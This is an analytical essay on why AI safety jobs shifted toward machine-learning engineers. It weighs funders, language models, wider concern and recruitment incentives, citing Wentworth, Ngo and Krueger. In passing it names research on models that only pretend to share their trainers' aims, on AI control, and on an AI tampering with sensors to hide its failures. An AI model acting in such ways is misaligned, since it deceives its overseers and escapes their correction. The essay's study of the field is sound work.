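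### More posts, or different posts

80,000 Hours accepts that language models explain some of the field's growth since 2017, but thinks AI safety would have grown far less without active field-building. Its main evidence is a 2023 survey by Coefficient, in which over 60% of respondents named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their careers. Coefficient found some of the respondents through field-building organisations, and 80,000 Hours is a field-builder that receives funding from Coefficient. Few of the 329 respondents named programmes that taught machine learning. Seven listed Redwood's bootcamps and six listed MATS, while university groups and 80,000 Hours came up far more often. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when the machine learning programmes were new and small.

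80,000 Hours is probably right that field-building made the field larger, but this does not explain why the new jobs went to engineers. Doubling every AI safety grant in 2018 would have roughly doubled the number of jobs without changing the share held by mathematicians. MIRI's free workshops were field-building too, and MIRI used them to look for people with a taste for logic. Money could change the kind of job as well as the number only if funders preferred experiments.

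By 2025 Open Philanthropy clearly favoured experiments on language models. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, in grants typically of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could ask for anything from credits to use a company's model to the cost of founding an institute. Most of the areas involved experiments on language models, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave or testing whether it only pretends to share its trainers' aims. The funder starred eight favourite areas and warned of a high bar in three, including conceptual research on the risks and entirely new ideas for aligning superintelligence. It did invite some theory, including work on why models generalise as they do, but an applicant guided by the list would have proposed an experiment.

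Coefficient gives its reason in the 2025 letter. Early that year, its technical team saw that better AI was making experimental safety work more tractable, so that progress was now limited by money and talent rather than by a lack of useful research paradigms. Berger and Oehlsen similarly write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that recent advances let researchers study concrete examples of long-predicted risks. If Coefficient is right about its own motives, language models changed what looked worth funding and the grants then created the posts, so the money is not a competing explanation for the change in hiring.

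Funders still had a lot of influence over the pace. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called the previous year's spending on technical safety too slow. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior grant-makers and was disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. Berger also thought "we didn't update fast enough" on how AI progress was changing the value of this work. Language models did not automatically bring philanthropic money, since the largest funder took nearly five years after GPT-3 to act on the opportunity at scale.

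The delay is also a problem for the funding explanation. When Open Philanthropy's technical grants more than tripled in 2025, Andy Jones's appeal for engineers at Anthropic was over three years old, and OpenAI had been recruiting machine-learning experts for Superalignment since 2023. The increase in grants may have spread the demand for engineers to more organisations, but it cannot have started it. The 2022 money fits the timing better, though Jones was already writing in 2021. The explanation has to rely mainly on the AI companies' own money to account for the early demand, and much of that came from investors who were betting on language models.

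Philanthropic money is also becoming harder to separate from the models. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that most of what Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Neither their fortune nor FTX's began with language models. From now on, though, a rise in funding will usually be partly an effect of better models. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes (The Next Web, 2026). Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that older donors such as Moskovitz now have a lot at stake in AI too.

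### When FTX collapsed

FTX failed in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. If philanthropic money had been driving demand for experimenters, that demand should have weakened over the following year.

Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) describes a "sizable funding gap" in the areas that the Future Fund had supported, including AI risk. Open Philanthropy could not simply fill the gap, because its own available assets had fallen by half and then recovered to about three-quarters of their earlier value. It opened an emergency application process for groups that had lost FTX money, but held them to a higher bar than before, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

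Yet there is little sign that employers wanted fewer experimenters. Hobbhahn founded Apollo after his time at MATS in early 2023, and still found donors. OpenAI announced Superalignment that summer. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy made a grant to ARENA, which trains experimenters, the people for whom demand should have been falling. When a reader asked in 2024 why Open Philanthropy did not spend more on AI safety, the reply was that it lacked the staff to give the money away.

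Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, lost an FTX grant that was to pay for a period of research. Another funder covered part of Nanda's salary, and Open Philanthropy paid the rest. But Nanda had already worked at Anthropic, and a newcomer with a weaker record might not have found two replacement funders.

The timing makes this a poor test. ChatGPT arrived just as the money disappeared, and it would have raised demand while the collapse lowered it. The Future Fund had also operated for only a few months, and its $20 million for AI was small compared with what the companies could spend. A funding crash during a quiet year for AI would be a better test, but there hasn't been one. The episode does suggest that the demand for experimenters did not depend on FTX or any other single donor, though the companies' budgets may have kept it going.

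### Paying for theory and policy

Another way to separate the effect of money from that of the models is to look at funding for a different kind of work, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s Alignment Project. It offers grants of up to £1 million and seeks contributions from fields as far apart as cognitive science and information theory. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also lists complexity theory, economic theory and game theory. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million. It argues that today's dominant methods may not scale as expected, and that the field would then need foundational and conceptual work that does not fail in the same cases as the big companies' work. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short comment on the launch, called the research agenda "surprisingly theoretical".

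UK AISI reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. Fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded, which is about the same rate as for MATS. Evidently, plenty of researchers will do theoretical work on alignment if someone pays for it. This supports the claim that funders can change the kinds of posts available, and counts against the idea that more money automatically means more engineers.

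It also shows that money can replace the old way of recruiting researchers while the subject stays the same. MIRI looked for theorists among its own readers and workshop guests. The Alignment Project advertised to universities worldwide and assessed proposals by criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the team's ability, so an economist could apply without knowing anyone in Berkeley.

Coefficient has begun to fund far more of this kind of work. Its biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that aims at rigorous alignment research. It also gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. The two grants total about a sixth of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects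 to commit in 2026. They do not mean a return to the field of 2015, however. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the sum depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, which would be an unusual condition for an institute of pure theorists.

Policy jobs offer similar but less direct evidence. Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI governance, and the listing for its *Request for Proposals* in that area calls for political, bureaucratic and communication skills alongside research and software engineering. 80,000 Hours advises people who want policy careers to study economics and political science, volunteer on campaigns and apply for policy fellowships. If money alone had produced the demand for engineers, these jobs would require Python too. Instead, their requirements match the work, as the language-model explanation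 would predict.

Funders have found it harder to interest people in the jobs they fund. Kairos, a field-building organisation, runs a fellowship for students who might build AI safety groups at universities, but most of the fellows have gone into research instead. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that the field will train about 2,000 fellows for research in 2026 and only about 300 for everything else. One round of a policy fellowship at the think tank IAPS drew thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people applied when IAPS advertised a job helping to run the fellowship.

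## The case that wider concern about AI changed who applied

According to the supply-side explanation, safety employers would have hired strong machine-learning researchers in the 2010s but could not get them. These researchers had good offers elsewhere, and most of their colleagues thought AI risk was silly to work on. The people willing to apply anyway were mostly those who had read the arguments and believed them. Concern about AI risk then spread from this small community to machine-learning researchers, governments and the public, a process called mainstreaming. Machine-learning researchers started applying, and employers hired them.

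On this account, employers could start hiring engineers without changing their standards, once enough good engineers applied. This explanation doesn't fit MIRI, which had little machine learning to do, but it could fit the groups at OpenAI and DeepMind that already ran experiments.

### A worry that could harm a career

David Krueger, now a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, has argued with colleagues about AI risk for over a decade. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), he says he was, as far as he knows, the second person to enter AI research largely out of worry about human extinction. He began a master's degree at Montreal in 2013, when it was a leading centre for deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. He wanted to know what the experts thought about the danger, and found that most had not thought about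 it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger replied that it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made concern about AI harder to ignore. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Canadian radio and shared the broadcast with the research group. Krueger objected by email, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger thinks researchers engaged with the book's arguments only because the press coverage annoyed them and they felt they had to defend their field.

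Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. Naomi Saphra, who studies the insides of neural networks at Harvard, told the publication Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that the old academic attitude was the suspicion one has of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

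Students seem to have changed their minds before their professors did. Krueger remembers a period when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had that conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference he went to. A doctoral student needs a supervisor's approval and references, so the professor's opinion could keep a willing student out of the field. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) write more generally in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that young researchers may avoid a topic they consider important if they think their community does not value it and reviewers will reject their papers.

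### Useful first, frightening later

Krueger dates the surge of interest in alignment to 2020 and attributes it to alignment methods being useful for language models. GPT-3 could do far more than it did when simply asked, and getting good results from it took specialised skill. Alignment researchers had already worked on methods for this kind of problem, such as reward modelling, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Companies that want a chatbot to follow instructions can use this method whether or not they worry about extinction.

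Krueger writes that within a few years AI researchers went from dismissing the alignment problem to treating it as a core technical problem. Most of the newcomers still did not take the risk of extinction seriously. Krueger is the best source for the claim that alignment became mainstream, but he attributes the first wave of interest to the subject's practical value, which fits poorly with an explanation based on concern. An applicant's motive may not matter much to an employer, since someone who has spent two years on reward modelling for a product can also run a safety experiment.

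Starting in 2021, and more so in 2022, AI professors and other researchers with long careers began telling Krueger they were seriously worried about extinction and asking him what to do. Some first hinted at their worry to see how he would react.

Krueger may have overestimated the change, because he campaigns on this issue and worried colleagues were more likely to approach him than unworried ones. In April 2023 he wrote in *Facing AI extinction* that many researchers still played down the danger. According to the memoir, too, the change did not reach everyone.

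Surveys from the time support a more limited claim. In May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Among those who took a side, 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed objected only to the comparison with nuclear war.

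The respondents were only about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified, and Americans were overrepresented. But even if the true share was half as large, the pool of possible recruits before ChatGPT would still have included more than 1,100 people in one branch of AI. That is several times the roughly 300 alignment researchers Aschenbrenner counted worldwide in 2023.

Few AI researchers were ready to apply for safety jobs in early 2022. That February and March, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers, nearly all of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 first needed to learn more, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive.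 Gates tended not to ask the most sceptical people, so the real share of interested researchers was probably lower.

Some of those who were not interested told Gates they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems, which experiments on language models later provided. This suggests that the work itself may have attracted applicants, and that better essays about future AI would not have persuaded them.

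More recently, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bostrom's argument that AI would seek power. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which does not fit the detailed figures, but by either figure most of the experts had not absorbed the conceptual writing.

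These seem to be the people the supply-side explanation depends on, who know machine learning and accept that the risks deserve attention but didn't come to the field through its literature. But their concern was often mild. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the safety ideas. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and those who already cared about safety were probably more likely to answer.

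### The 2023 statement and the government institutes

Krueger initiated a public statement to break the taboo. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, whose online course had brought Krueger into the field, but leaders from Meta did not.

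The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* aimed to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge", meaning that people should know that experts are worried and know that everyone else knows it too. That could matter a good deal to a student. If a professor called alignment a waste of time, the student could now point out that the two most cited computer scientists in the world took the danger seriously. The statement came too late to explain the interest of 2020 to 2022, but it may have made it easier for people who were already worried to change jobs.

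Governments began hiring in the same year. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June to lead Britain's new AI taskforce, the responsible department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023). The recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft as well as safety groups such as Redwood Research. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director, and Krueger helped plan the research. BusinessCloud reported that hundreds of people had applied for the technical posts.

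The taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which had over 30 technical researchers within a year of Hogarth's arrival and now has more than 100 technical staff, according to UK AISI. Technical staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that many had turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. A few years in government may help a career, but probably not enough to explain giving up that much money. Their choice is some of the best evidence that concern, or at least a sense of public duty, affects where machine-learning experts apply.

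Mainstreaming changed who applied, and it also created a new employer. Politicians' worries about AI led to the institute, which tested real models and needed people who could write the code. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. The American one is much smaller, with about $10 million for 2026, compared with £360 million of public money for the British one. These budgets are part of the demand for researchers, though concern about AI helped to create them.

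### A field without a rationalist route

Natural language processing is a useful comparison because its researchers trained in university departments of computer science and linguistics, and the field had no equivalent of LessWrong or MIRI's workshops. If language models also changed the work and the jobs there, an explanation of the change in AI safety does not have to rely on anything specific to the safety community.

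Large language models changed natural language processing (NLP) research very quickly. In 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history of the field based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on the subjects of recent doctoral theses. He felt he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. After ChatGPT came out, Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI saw problems that many colleagues were working on disappear in a day. Some doctoral students formed support groups.

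Jobs changed along with the research. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, the AI company Hugging Face dismissed some of its research team. Nazneen Rajani, who worked there, learned that the remaining researchers, who had mostly chosen their own projects, would now have to build large models or train them to follow instructions. Hugging Face had changed what it wanted from its existing staff. It did not need a new kind of applicant, and Rajani had not become more worried about AI.

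The comparison is seriously limited because NLP was already experimental before language models. Its researchers only changed the kind of experiments they ran, while alignment researchers had to move from argument to experiment. Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale, says that ten years ago people were already building datasets and training neural networks on them to see what happened, though McCoy also says that some old philosophical debates about language suddenly became "empirically testable".

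NLP also became a source of recruits for AI safety. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University who worked on the 2022 survey, now works at Anthropic. While checking results submitted to a public ranking of language systems, Bowman noticed that larger systems built on simple old ideas kept winning, which led him to wonder what would happen if the trend continued for a few years. Julian Michael, the survey's first author, also became an alignment researcher.

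These are only two careers, but they suggest another way language models could have increased the number of applicants. A researcher whose topic has vanished needs a new one, and may choose alignment because it is interesting and uses the same skills. Such researchers could have filled many safety jobs even if nobody had become more worried about AI.

### Two paths from the same models

Language models could have changed hiring along either of these paths:

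```
Demand:  language models → experiments on real models → employers ask for ML engineering

Supply:  language models → concern among ML researchers → more of them apply
```

Job adverts and applicants can both change at once, and either change leads to more machine-learning engineers in safety jobs. Separating the two effects requires looking at adverts and applicants independently. If only the adverts change, a mathematician whom an employer would have welcomed in 2015 loses out a few years later to a programmer who would have applied in either year. If only the applicants change, the job goes to a programmer who would not have applied in 2015.

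Testing whether wider concern about AI changed who applied would require one employer's applications over several years, including each applicant's background and the hiring standard used. No employer seems to have published this. Most available figures are totals, which don't show whether the extra applicants were engineers or readers of LessWrong. For example, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. The programme also became larger and better known over that time, which would attract both groups.

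If employers' demand for engineers grows faster than the number willing to apply, vacancies become harder to fill and pay rises. Jones was short of engineers at Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 the British taskforce described its recruits as among the hardest people in the world to hire. Institute staff turned down pay packages worth millions. This indirect evidence suggests that demand grew faster than supply, at least for experienced people. However, some of the rise in pay has nothing to do with safety, because product teams compete for the same engineers.

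Beginners may be in surplus, since programmes like MATS now turn most of them away. Having more applicants let employers be choosier and grow faster. But Anthropic was short of engineers at the beginning, which suggests that a new supply of them did not start the change in hiring.

Whether concern was a separate cause depends on what would have happened without language models. Bengio's experience comes close to a natural experiment, because the model was new but much the same arguments for worry had been available to him since about 2014. He had debated them with Krueger for years and rejected them. Then he tried ChatGPT and had a "visceral" reaction, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, and needed the winter and much of the spring to adjust to how soon AI might surpass people.

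Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist then at Google, was another sceptic. He went to a dinner OpenAI held on the implications of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right only because GPT-2 was not capable enough to do any harm (*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*). The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) also linked the growing worry at the time of the statement to recent advances in language models.

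For people like Bengio, then, language models had their effect partly through mainstreaming, so the two are not competing explanations. Some concern had other origins. Krueger became alarmed in 2012, after Hinton's course convinced him that deep learning worked, and *Superintelligence* started a public debate six years before GPT-3. But by Krueger's account, that debate brought him mostly mockery from other researchers. It may have mattered more later, because people who had spent years rejecting the argument already knew it when ChatGPT made them reconsider.

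### New applicants and old criteria

Interviews published in 2026 give an idea of what happens when applicants change and employers do not. They covered 18 professionals from other fields who were making serious efforts to enter AI safety, and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, healthcare and government. Most of the interviewees came forward after the same interviewers published an article about problems in the field's hiring, so people with complaints were probably overrepresented.

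The professionals said they worried about catastrophic risk and felt a sense of responsibility, which for some had grown stronger with parenthood. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Five interviewees thought public discussion of AI risk was reaching people far outside the existing community, but they also mentioned upheaval in government, non-profit and technology jobs. Some of the new candidates may therefore have come because of layoffs.

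Hiring managers reported hundreds of applications for single posts, and one organisation received 670 for a special-projects job. Yet posts stayed open for months. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals eventually felt they could not keep going.

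These people mostly wanted jobs in areas such as operations, policy or communications, where employers may have different standards from those for research. Even so, their experience suggests that new applicants alone are not enough to change who gets hired. They were concerned about AI and willing to apply, but many employers did not know how to judge their abilities. Machine-learning engineers who became interested in AI safety after 2020 had an easier time, because employers like Anthropic were already looking for them and had a coding test ready.

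## The case that recruits and incentives changed the research, and not the reverse

The people an employer hires affect its next projects, as well as being chosen to suit its current ones. AI safety may have become empirical because it recruited people suited to experiments and then rewarded work that gave visible results. In that case, the new recruits came before the new research, and language models mattered less than in the usual explanation.

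Two critics of the field have made parts of this case. John Wentworth, the theorist who mentored Ryan Kidd in the MATS pilot, blamed the field's incentives and its main source of recruits in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, described in *What just happened?* (2026) how safety researchers at the AI companies came to do work that also made AI more capable. Both men favour theoretical research, so they have some interest in concluding that the field was wrong to move away from it.

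### Why easy problems win

Wentworth begins with a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. He thinks most AI safety researchers do the same, working on easy problems instead of the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given and tries to explain how it happened.

Wentworth gives part of the explanation through a story about two new graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people's other evidence is misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she has made no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and produces a toy result. Wentworth thinks the result doesn't help with any problem that matters,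 but Bob feels he is making progress and his funders can see it, so he stays.

The mix of researchers can shift without anyone being lazy or dishonest, and without any recruit changing. Suppose 50 people start out like Alice and 50 like Bob, and that after each grant 40% of those like Alice and 80% of those like Bob continue. After two grants, 8 people like Alice and 32 like Bob remain.

Wentworth contrasts hard problems with easy ones, though, and he says that theorists are not the only people who make headway on the hard ones. His story explains the empirical turn only if experiments also give visible results more reliably than theory does, which seems true. An experiment on a language model usually produces some numbers within a few months, while a theorist may have only a better idea of why the problem is hard.

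Some researchers recognise the pressure. One replied to Wentworth that nearly all junior researchers chase papers for too long, and that short grants, which require visible progress, had delayed their own decision to stop. A commenter on Ngo's history made a similar complaint about AI control, which is research on preventing harm from an AI even if it is misaligned. The commenter said that Redwood Research had its own detailed reasons for working on control, but junior people on small grants and training programmes had to start building things by about the third day. The commenter thought these junior people might have done better to spend six weeks reading and writing about the reasons first.

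But a constant pressure can't explain why the field changed when it did. If 50 new Alices and 50 new Bobs arrive every round, their numbers level off at about 83 and 250, and the Bobs' share stays at three-quarters. That share rises further only if experiments become easier or funders become less patient. Language models made experiments easier, so Wentworth's selection effect may have amplified the models' influence on the field.

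Wentworth thinks selection also operates on ideas inside the AI companies. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to powerful AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam meets two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view rules out racing, but Paul's can perhaps be stretched to allow it, so Sam adopts Paul's. The version that spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes. Wentworth is clearly alluding to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. If something like this happened, it affected hiring too, because a company that sees alignment as a machine-learning problem will advertise for machine-learning experts, as OpenAI did in 2023.

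A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff wrote in a reply to Ngo that in 2018 the company steered researchers who were asked about extinction towards calling such talk science-fiction alarmism and saying that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. It took months of internal lobbying to change this and let the safety team publish more. But the resistance came from middle managers who did not know enough about the subject, not from the top, so a company can end up with a convenient view of safety without its chief executive choosing it.

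The last of Wentworth's mechanisms is psychological. Carol, another newcomer, notices that an AI able to tamper with sensors could hide its failures, so people could no longer find and fix them by trial and error. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but she sees no first step and within seconds goes back to an easier version. She tells herself that this will still help, or that future AI will solve the rest. More often she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful.

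This is the weakest part of the argument, because Wentworth treats any reason Carol might give as a rationalisation, which leaves her no way to show that her choice was sensible. He admits that he is being unfair to the people he describes. When one commenter doubted that anybody behaves like Carol, another answered that five years earlier people had said openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends. That suggests some people avoided hard problems, but they did so knowingly and openly.

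### Whom the field recruited

Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment. He believes that university effective altruism groups had been the main way into alignment for several years, and that they attracted ordinary science and engineering students from ordinary universities. He thinks such students do not know enough to see a first step on the hard problems. He would instead recruit people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He does not insist on the credential, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself, but after trying to train people he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also keep the new recruits mostly apart from the existing field to keep them from picking up its habits. His model is ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment where most of the people he met seemed to see ways into the hard problems.

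A reviewer who marked the post down commented that Wentworth gets checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS scholars. Figures from MATS support the complaint. Only about 20% of the scholars in its previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In the latest round, more applicants came through personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong or 80,000 Hours than through AI safety student groups.

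These figures describe where people were when they applied, and some of the professionals may have first heard about alignment in a student group years before. Wentworth also gets some support from Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, in which respondents mentioned university groups far more often than machine-learning programmes. Student groups probably introduced many people to the field, but MATS turned most applicants away, so its scholars are a poor match for the typical student he describes.

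It is also unclear why unexceptional students would make a field experimental. One reason may be that experimental work takes less time to learn. Andy Jones thought a good programmer with some mathematics could learn enough machine learning in a few months, whereas Wentworth thinks people need years of study before they can make progress on the hard problems. If a field recruits young people and expects results within one short programme, most of them will have to do experiments. If this is right, the length of the grants and programmes changed the research as much as the students did.

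Much of the disagreement is about whether easy problems are worth solving. The critical reviewer called much of what Wentworth complains about "correct prioritization by tractability". If a researcher has almost no chance of solving the most important problem, a less important one may be a better use of a career. Wentworth grants in his selection story that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but he assumes in the rest of his post that they are not.

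A commenter defended work on the easy problems with a comparison from the history of AI. Many specialists in language and vision long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that would never lead to real understanding, even well after the first GPT models. They had a theory of what the hard problem was, but the progress came from people who ignored that theory. Emergent misalignment is a similar case in safety research, since no theory predicted it. Even Ngo praises Owain Evans's work, along with research on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. He objects to research that only asks whether a method works in the short term, but he considers experiments that try to explain something surprising to be real science.

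The reviewer also repeated the alignment researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. On this view, expecting more of alignment sets a very high standard. Another reviewer liked the streetlight argument and agreed that effective altruist recruitment was a problem, but thought people with good research taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the central problem.

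### Safety arguments for building stronger models

In Ngo's history, alignment began a "partial paradigm shift" towards experiments well before GPT-3, around the time that OpenAI was founded, in 2015, and Open Philanthropy entered the field. The main arguments came from Christiano, who had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and had written several agent foundations papers. Christiano thought people might build very capable AI with known methods, without any new insight into intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AI. If he was right, researchers could start work on aligning it at once, with existing methods.

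According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI. Daniel Dewey's main reason for not giving MIRI more was that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers and so would do little to attract new people. This is the best evidence that recruitment shaped research, because it shows a funder judging a line of research partly by its appeal to the recruits it wanted, three years before GPT-3.

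Christiano joined OpenAI, and by about 2018 he and others had several proposals for scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI more capable than they are, including debate. But Ngo writes that the engineering work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to give answers that people prefer. It started with agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments and moved on to language models.

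This work had large commercial value. OpenAI reported that human raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way, to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. In a footnote, Ngo reports Beth Barnes's objection that the comparison probably overstates the gain, because the developers had trained InstructGPT to please the same kind of raters. He accepted, in reply to a commenter, that this could shrink the effect a great deal. Even a much smaller gain would have given companies a reason to hire people who could do this work, whether or not they worried about extinction.

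Ngo calls the culture that grew up around such work "pragmatic alignment". People justified their projects by the effects they expected on the future of AI, and almost never challenged colleagues who misused such arguments. One common argument was that slow progress now would create an "overhang" of cheap computing power and untried ideas, which would make later progress dangerously sudden, so it was safer to go faster today. Ngo noticed that people used this argument to defend speeding up whatever they worked on, while assuming that something else would limit progress.

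Ngo also thinks the label "alignment" stretched to cover almost anything. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project to let a model browse the internet. John Schulman presented it as alignment work because a model that could look things up might be more honest, and several researchers who had come to OpenAI to work on alignment joined the project. ChatGPT then reused much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team replied that they had told everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad. So not everyone who worked on alignment at OpenAI accepted such arguments, but the project went ahead.

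The most substantial criticism came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. Marks said that in Christiano's position they would have made the same choices, because researchers had to study RLHF first. Without a simple method to compare debate with, nobody could tell whether it was adding anything. Marks also argued that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will make the products more valuable. That would explain the overlap between safety work and product work without assuming that anyone deceived themselves.

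Ngo conceded that he could not show that this work had done more harm than good. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised an OpenAI paper on training models to summarise text with human feedback. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had expected the method to break down under too much optimisation and had measured where it did. Ngo said the comment moved him a little towards thinking the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

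For hiring, what these people built matters more than whether they were fooling themselves. In Ngo's account, safety researchers helped to bring about GPT-3, which the language-model explanation treats as an outside event. Dario Amodei, who led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, argued for larger models partly because alignment research needed them. In 2019, he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving, who now runs Resolution, remembers that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano says he did not support the scaling of GPT-2.

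So people who wanted to do safety experiments helped to build the models that later made such experiments common. If they had never joined OpenAI, somebody would probably have built large language models anyway, though perhaps later. Hao thinks only OpenAI could have produced them, but Ngo disagrees, because computing was getting steadily cheaper. One commenter guessed that the safety community made the models arrive two to four years earlier at most. If that is roughly right, the community's early recruits affected when employers began to want experimenters more than whether they would.

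Anthropic's first paper, on training a general-purpose assistant, supports the usual account, in which the research changed first. It says earlier alignment researchers had an excuse for working on narrow or speculative problems, because no capable general-purpose AI existed to study, and that language models had removed this excuse. Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic was creating the assistant it then proposed to align. But Anthropic could create it only because large language models already existed.

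### Which changed first

The two explanations make different predictions about individual employers:

| What to look at | If recruits and incentives led | If language models led |
|---|---|---|
| New hires' experience of machine learning | Rises before projects become experimental | Rises afterwards |
| Theorists already in the field | Leave, or lose their funding | Stay, and many take up experiments |
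| Timing | Differs with each group's hiring and funders | Clusters after GPT-3 and ChatGPT |

The few cases with known dates do not all support the view that recruits changed the research. Ngo remembers that when he joined DeepMind's technical safety team in 2018, it hired mainly people without traditional machine-learning backgrounds, because few machine-learning researchers at the company took its subject seriously. Yet the team was already doing experiments. In 2019, Ngo worked with Jan Leike and Miljan Martic on training characters in a virtual world to follow written instructions. The experimental work came before the recruits conventionally trained to do it, the reverse of the order we would expect if recruits had changed the research. This is one person's memory of one team, though, and people without a machine-learning background may still have been good programmers.

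Christiano and Evan Hubinger also fit the language-model explanation better than the recruits-and-incentives one, at least on who did the work. Both wrote theory and later worked on experiments, so the same people changed the kind of research they did. But Christiano made the move before GPT-3, so language models of that size cannot have caused it.

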